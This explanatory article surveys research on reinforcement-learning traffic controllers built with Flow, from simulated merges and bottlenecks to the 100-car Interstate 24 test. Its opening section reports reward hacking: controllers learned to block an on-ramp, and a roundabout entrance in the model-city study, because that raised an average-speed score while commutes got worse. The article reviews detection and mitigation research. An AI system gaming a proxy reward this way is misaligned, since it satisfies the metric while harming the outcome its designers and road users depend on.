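Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have used Flow to examine this kind of failure, which they call reward hacking. In reward hacking, a controller scores well on its reward but does badly on the real objective.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained controllers with PPO on Flow's merge and bottleneck networks. The true objective was to keep commutes short and accelerations low. They tried four flawed substitutes, and three of them led to a fall in the true reward:

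- giving too little weight to a penalty for lane changes;
- replacing commute time with average speed;
- measuring speed only near the merge.

The fourth, too small a penalty for acceleration, did no such harm.

In the average-speed case, which became the standard example, the AVs enter from the ramp. With small neural networks, the AVs merged, which slowed the highway a little. With larger networks, they stopped on the ramp, so the highway traffic never had to make room. Suppose merging would slow all 20 cars to 18 m/s. If one car waits on the ramp while the other 19 travel at 20 m/s, the average is 19 m/s, which is higher even though the waiting car's passengers never arrive.

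Although the benchmark reward penalizes unequal speeds, it would not reliably prevent this. In the same example, merging scores higher when the target speed is 25 m/s, but blocking the ramp scores higher when it is 30 m/s. The 2018 merge task also uses average speed as its final score, so 14.95 m/s does not by itself mean that everyone's journey got shorter.

Pan and colleagues found that the behaviour changed suddenly as the networks grew, which they call a phase transition. A smooth trend among small networks may therefore not predict the change. They also found that when the AVs could adjust their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about level and the true reward fell.

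They then tried to detect bad controllers by comparing each controller's actions with those of a trusted one. In the average-speed case, the trusted controller had a single hidden layer of four units. They scored each detector by its chance of ranking a bad controller as more suspicious than a good one, where guessing gives 50%. Their three main detectors scored between 53% and 71% in the average-speed case, but two of them reached 89% on the bottleneck, so how well the method works depends on the kind of failure.

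Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured how much damage the blocked ramp does. Their proxy was average speed, and their true objective was low total commute time. They showed that a small number of AVs can make traffic worse or better, depending on the training objective. AVs that imitated human drivers had a true reward of −2.28 thousand. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to −57.38 thousand, about 25 times worse, while training on the true objective raised it to −0.93 thousand.

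Average speed had looked like a sensible proxy for short commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher speeds went with shorter commutes when the AVs drove like people, but Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the proxy and the objective in their version of the task. These results are compatible because Laidlaw's team measured individual moments of human-like driving, while Pan's team measured whole runs by controllers from early and late in PPO training. A proxy can track the objective during human-like driving and fail once a controller does things that people rarely do.

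Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised controllers for entering situations that are rare in ordinary driving. Their controller maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})},$$

where $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the average proxy reward of controller π, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distributions $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ describe how often the learned controller and the human-like one meet each situation and take each action. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}}-1$ under the learned controller. If a learned controller spends half its time stopped on the ramp and a human-like one spends 0.1% of its time there, the ratio for that situation is 500 and the divergence is about 250. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TRPO uses, would be under 3.

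The best form of the penalty raised the true reward to −1.15 thousand, half as far below zero as the reward for human-like driving. Most other forms did almost as well in traffic, including simple ones that only compared actions. One form had a good median of −1.34 thousand but a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand across five seeds, so at least one of its runs must have scored very badly.

These results depend on choosing the right penalty strength. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object that Laidlaw's team chose it by looking at the true reward, which a designer would not have in practice. On the traffic task, their proxy and true reward share terms for acceleration and following distance, and differ only in that the proxy uses speed and the true reward uses commute time. They train the controller against the worst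 reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. This improved its worst-case performance, but the designer still has to guess the correlation, which they set to 0.3 for traffic.

Another approach is to correct the reward itself. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started with average speed as the reward and learned a correction from comparisons between the ramp-blocking controller and a human-like one. When a comparison favours the human-like run, the method tends to lower the reward for the other run rather than raise the reward for the human-like one. The repaired reward produced controllers that beat human-like driving. But traffic was the only one of the four tasks where the method never had a statistically significant lead over every alternative, and learning a reward from scratch did about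 as well early on. The comparisons also came from a program that knew the true objective. People might agree less readily on which of two simulated merges was better, especially if they disagree about how long a driver on the ramp should have to wait.

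## Do the gains survive independent cars and real roads?

A single AV can damp traffic waves more easily on a ring than on a highway. On a ring of 22 cars, the drivers behind the AV are also the drivers ahead of it, so a wave that it only partly damps soon returns, and the AV can damp it further. On a highway the wave moves on upstream, so the AV can damp it only once. In *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*, Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022) give this as one of two reasons why controllers trained on rings may fail elsewhere. The other is that nobody cuts in on a single-lane ring.

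An AV on a highway also gets little information about whether it is helping. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) points out that an AV that responds only to the cars ahead affects the traffic behind it but gets no feedback from that traffic. The paper proposes connected AVs that also respond to the vehicles behind them.

These differences matter for a claim in Vinitsky's 2019 Berkeley post, that an AV share of 3–4% is enough "to begin easing congestion". Vinitsky attributes this to "existing research" without naming a study. The claim is modest, since congestion could begin to ease long before jams disappear, but 3–4% is slightly below even the 4.5% share that one AV makes up among 22 cars. Vinitsky also left open whether AVs would do as well without the central computer that controlled them all in the 2018 benchmarks.

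### How many AVs does theory call for?

Wu, Bayen and Mehta, in *Stabilizing traffic with autonomous vehicles*, a 2018 conference paper, calculated how many human drivers one AV can compensate for. They followed a small oscillation in speed as it passed from car to car. Let $|T_H(j\omega)|$ be the factor by which a human driver enlarges or shrinks an oscillation of frequency ω, and $|T_R(j\omega)|$ the same factor for the AV. A string of $n$ human drivers and one AV does not amplify the oscillation if

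$$|T_R(j\omega)|\,|T_H(j\omega)|^{n}\le 1$$

at every frequency. For example, if each driver enlarges a disturbance by 5%, 16 drivers make it 2.2 times as large, so the AV must pass on less than 46% of what reaches it. It does this by letting the gap ahead of it absorb the change. The researchers limited how far that gap could shrink, for safety, and how far it could grow, so that the AV would not lag far behind.

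One AV could stabilise up to 16 IDM drivers in all traffic conditions, a share of about 6%. Fewer AVs would still stabilise traffic at some speeds, so this result doesn't contradict the 3–4% claim. It assumes evenly spaced AVs, a single lane, identical drivers with no reaction delay, and small disturbances. The threshold also depends on how unstable the drivers are and how strongly the AV is allowed to react. Bahavarnia and Taha's ring of 24 drivers, for example, needed 14% AVs.

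### Independent cars at a bottleneck

In their 2020 bottleneck study, Vinitsky and colleagues replaced the central controller with 20 to 200 AVs that act independently and do not communicate. The road is again the simplified Bay Bridge, where a jam cuts the outflow to about 1,550 cars an hour. Each AV carries a copy of the same neural network, which computes an acceleration from that car's own observations every 2.5 seconds. The network controls the car only on the stretch before the bottleneck, where an AV can wait and hold back the cars behind it.

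In the version with the most information, an AV observes the nearest car ahead and behind in each lane, its own speed and position, and how long it has been stopped. It also receives the number of cars in the bottleneck and the average speeds on nearby stretches of road, which roadside sensors or cameras would have to measure.

All the AVs receive the same reward, the number of cars that have just left the road. This makes learning difficult, because the reward doesn't isolate the effect of one AV's waiting, and the effect of entering the bottleneck shows up at least 20 steps later.

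The open road gives AVs an incentive to hold back, because an AV stops collecting rewards when it leaves. Suppose two AVs are waiting at the entrance. If both go, they cause a jam and each gets 1. If only one goes, traffic flows well and the outflow is worth 2, but only the AV that stayed behind collects it. If both wait, both get nothing, yet neither would gain by going alone. The AVs can therefore learn to wait too long. To prevent this, the group sent every departing car back to the entrance during training, which turned the road into a loop. The group switched this off for the tests in case the AVs had learned to exploit it.

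The learning algorithm was TD3 (twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains additional networks to estimate the future reward of each action, then adjusts the controller towards actions with higher estimates. TD3 learns from stored experience, which goes out of date as the other AVs change how they drive. Training was fairly stable with 10% AVs but erratic with 40%. For each fixed AV share, the group trained 35 copies of the controller from different random seeds and kept the best, so the scores below somewhat overstate how well a typical training run does.

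| AV share | Outflow (cars per hour) | Gain over 1,550 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,817 | 17% |
| 10% | 1,888 | 22% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 28% |
| 40% | 2,034 | 31% |

These figures are for the AVs with the most information, when 3,500 cars arrive per hour. At a 5% AV share, the paper's abstract reports a 20% gain and its results section reports 15%, but the outflows in the table give 17%.

A 5% share of AVs brought more than half the gain that a 40% share did. Since the road could carry 2,300 cars an hour before it jammed, the 5% share recovered about a third of the lost capacity. This is good evidence that a few AVs can help on roads other than a ring, although the simulated capacity drop is larger than those on real highways. The AVs also depended little on roadside data, since removing it at a 10% share reduced traffic by only about 100 cars an hour.

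The group compared the learned controllers with ALINEA, an established rule for traffic lights that limit the flow onto a road. ALINEA counts the cars in the bottleneck and adjusts the target inflow $q$:

$$q_{k+1}=q_k+K(n_{\text{crit}}-\hat n),$$

where $\hat n$ is the recent average count, $n_{\text{crit}}$ is the desired count, and $K$ sets the strength of the correction. The light then converts the target into a cycle time. With four lanes and a green phase that lets two cars through per lane, a target of 2,400 cars an hour gives a 12-second cycle.

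The researchers also had AVs follow this rule by waiting one cycle before entering. The learned controllers beat this hand-designed version at every AV share. The hand-designed version is weak because the cars behind each AV follow it in, an average of 19 cars at a 5% AV share. A traffic light did much better, and the learned controllers matched it only when 40% of the cars were AVs. A city that could install a light would therefore have little reason to wait for AVs, at least on this road.

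The number of followers also explains why a controller tuned for one AV share can fail at another. Suppose the bottleneck jams when more than 11 cars enter at once. At a 20% share, two AVs and their followers make 10 cars and can go together, but at 10% they make 20 cars and must take turns. The group's controller for a 10% share did much worse in traffic with 40% AVs than one trained for that share. Training on random shares between 5% and 40% largely solved this, with an outflow of about 1,850 cars an hour across that range.

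Lane changing was a more serious problem. Every figure in the table comes from a road where lane changes are not allowed. When the group allowed them without retraining the AVs, outflow fell sharply at low AV shares, because drivers moved into whichever lane was flowing and the AV no longer controlled them. With more AVs, another AV soon reached the front of the queue, so outflow fell less. Retraining with lane changes did not give strong results either.

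SUMO's cars change lanes instantly, which may exaggerate the loss, and the group suggests that a city could cheaply forbid lane changes by painting lines. Still, the 17% gain from 5% AVs applies to a road where lane changes are forbidden, and many bottlenecks allow them.

### From the simulator to model cars

In *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018), Jang, Remer and colleagues at Berkeley and the University of Delaware used a 1:25 scale model city to test controllers trained in Flow. Two lines of cars approached a roundabout, each led by an AV. Two of the seven cars were therefore AVs, a high share (29%). One network observed the surrounding traffic and commanded both AVs, so the experiment tested transfer to physical cars under centralised control.

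In simulation, the AV from the west learned to slow down and let the northern line go first. Without penalties for stopping or crawling, the controller had instead blocked one entrance so that traffic from the other could go fast. This scored well because cars that had not yet entered the simulation did not count towards the reward.

The researchers then copied the controllers to the model cars without further training. One trained on perfect information caused collisions and barely changed the average travel time. Another, trained with random errors in its observations and accelerations, cut the average from 15.7 to 14.8 seconds and the longest time from 24.0 to 18.7 seconds. The comparison is limited because it used only three runs for each learned controller and one run without AVs.

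Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, ran a larger test in the same city, with 47 baseline runs and between 18 and 37 for each controller. They varied the number of cars and their starting times. This time, training with random errors in both observations and accelerations made the controller drive too cautiously, and travel time rose by 9.2%. The controller trained without noise cut travel time by 3.5%. The acceleration errors were five times as large as in the first study, which may explain the reversal, but the result shows that adding noise does not reliably improve transfer.

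The best results came from training against an adversary, a second network that learned to disturb the AVs. Two versions saved just over 6% without a crash. A third, in which the adversary disturbed only the observations, saved 9.6% but had 10 crashes in 26 runs. The non-automated model cars followed the IDM, so neither study tested how people would respond.

### From rings to a multi-lane highway

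Kreidieh and colleagues tried to correct both weaknesses of the ring before testing their controllers on a highway. They first trained a network with one AV among 22 cars, then moved it to larger rings, with up to four AVs among 88 cars, so that each AV's actions had less effect on the traffic ahead of it. They also inserted and removed cars at random to imitate lane changes. The AVs shared one network but acted independently. Each received a reward for driving close to the uniform-flow speed without harsh acceleration, which made it easier to connect its reward to its own actions.

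The researchers used Flow to test the controllers on a simulated one-mile section of Interstate 210 in Los Angeles, with AVs making up 5% of the vehicles. Controllers trained without lane changes followed the car ahead too closely and repeatedly passed on stop-and-go waves. Those trained with cut-ins removed most of the waves, even though they had never trained on this highway. Training on larger rings also helped, but most of that benefit came from going from one AV to two.

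The measure of success was how long cars stood still, which can fall even when average speed falls too. When Kreidieh and colleagues trained AVs with four times as many lane changes as the highway had, cars spent less time stopped on the highway. But the AVs left large gaps even where traffic was light, which lowered average speed and throughput.

This result is more favourable to a small AV share than the result for the bottleneck with lane changes, probably because the tasks differ. An AV that is damping a wave needs enough space to avoid braking hard, and it can rebuild that space after someone cuts in. But an AV that is metering a bottleneck has to stop drivers from getting past it.

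### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest road test took place near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022. The CIRCLES consortium (Vanderbilt, Berkeley, Temple and Rutgers-Camden) ran it with help from Nissan and Tennessee's transport department, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. The consortium sent 100 cars onto a highway lined with cameras during the morning rush hour. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team trained more than 150 drivers, who followed two fixed routes. The cars had level 2 automation, which requires a driver to supervise.

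The control system was only partly decentralised. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (February 2025) describes two layers. A central Speed Planner used live traffic data to choose target speeds and sent them to the cars over the mobile phone network. On each car, a local controller used the factory-fitted sensors and overrode the standard adaptive cruise control. Some local controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, while others used hand-written rules or repeatedly calculated the best action from a model. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes the event only as a deployment of learned controllers on 100 vehicles, which overstates the role of reinforcement learning.

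*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers as single-agent algorithms scaled up to 100 cars. The fleet did not learn to cooperate the way the bottleneck AVs had to.

Flow's creators were closely involved, but the training method that the group published for this highway does not use Flow. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-lane simulator that replays speeds recorded on Interstate 24. The recorded car leads, followed by one AV and then 24 IDM drivers. This avoids calibrating a full traffic simulation, and training takes about six hours. The paper doesn't say whether this exact version ran in the November test.

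The reward also differs from those in most Flow experiments. It penalises harsh acceleration, very long or short gaps, and the fuel used by the AV and the cars behind it. The controller observes its own speed, the car ahead and the gap, and receives target speeds for up to 1 km down the road.

Two fixed rules can override the learned controller. If the AV falls more than 120 m or six seconds behind the car ahead, whichever distance is greater, it must accelerate. If a collision could occur within six seconds, it must brake at 3 m/s². To leave a margin, the software calculates this collision time as if the AV were travelling faster than it is, so two cars both travelling at 30 m/s must stay at least 30 m apart. Lichtlé and colleagues added another safety layer when they put the controller on real cars.

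Lichtlé and colleagues then simulated 200 cars on six recorded trips not used for training. With 4% AVs and lane changing, average miles per gallon rose by 6% to 15%. The largest gain, 15.4%, was on a trip with many stop-and-go waves, where throughput fell by 5%. That gain means the same journey takes 13.3% less fuel, although they call it a reduction in energy use of over 15%. Most of the benefit remained without the central speed targets.

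This result is the closest match to the 3–4% claim because it has the right share of AVs and includes lane changes. It supports the claim for fuel but does not show that more cars got through. Steady driving saves fuel partly because the AVs leave longer gaps, and the researchers describe a direct trade-off between fuel savings and throughput.

The share of AVs in the real test was probably similar or smaller. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* gives the length of the test road as 14.5 km. With an assumed four lanes in one direction and 30 cars per kilometre in each lane, it would hold 1,740 cars. All 100 test cars would make up 5.7% of them, and half the fleet would make up 2.9%. The local share would vary as the cars bunched up or spread out.

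Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), published before the data were available, said that one car could influence up to 20 around it. It described the experiment as based on an earlier closed-track study, and the figure is close to the number of human drivers on Stern's ring. However, those drivers could not leave or overtake, as drivers on an interstate can.

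All the fuel savings given here for Interstate 24 come from simulation. A road test has no exact baseline, because nobody can rerun the same rush hour without the AVs. The cameras can record how surrounding cars moved, but researchers have to estimate how those cars would have moved otherwise. Partly for this reason, researchers kept using simulation after the cars were on the road, and *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes a simulation framework for evaluating the traffic. A companion paper, *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), claims experimental evidence that a single AV dissipated waves in dense traffic. Its controller was an explicit rule, so the result supports using a few AVs more than it supports reinforcement learning.

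### When drivers change their routes

In a city, better traffic flow on one road can attract drivers from other routes, and total delay can then rise as the share of AVs increases. This cannot happen on any of these simulated roads. Economists and engineers study the effect with routing games, models in which each driver takes the quickest route given everyone else's choices.

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by two routes. Each route combines a wide road that always takes 45 minutes with a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road takes 20 minutes and every trip takes 65. A link joins the two narrow roads, but nobody uses it because it takes 30 minutes, which would make the trip 20 + 30 + 20 = 70 minutes.

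Now suppose that AVs cut the time needed to cross the link to almost zero. A driver who uses both narrow roads would at first need only 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 drivers have switched, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and every trip takes 80. Nobody can save time by switching back, because a wide road takes 45 minutes. This is a version of Braess's paradox, in which improving one road makes every journey longer.

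The example depends on AVs improving the link much more than the narrow roads. If AVs also doubled the capacity of the narrow roads, each would take 20 minutes with all 4,000 cars on it, and the trip time would fall to 40 minutes. The effect on total delay therefore depends on the AVs' share of traffic, where they drive and which roads they improve.
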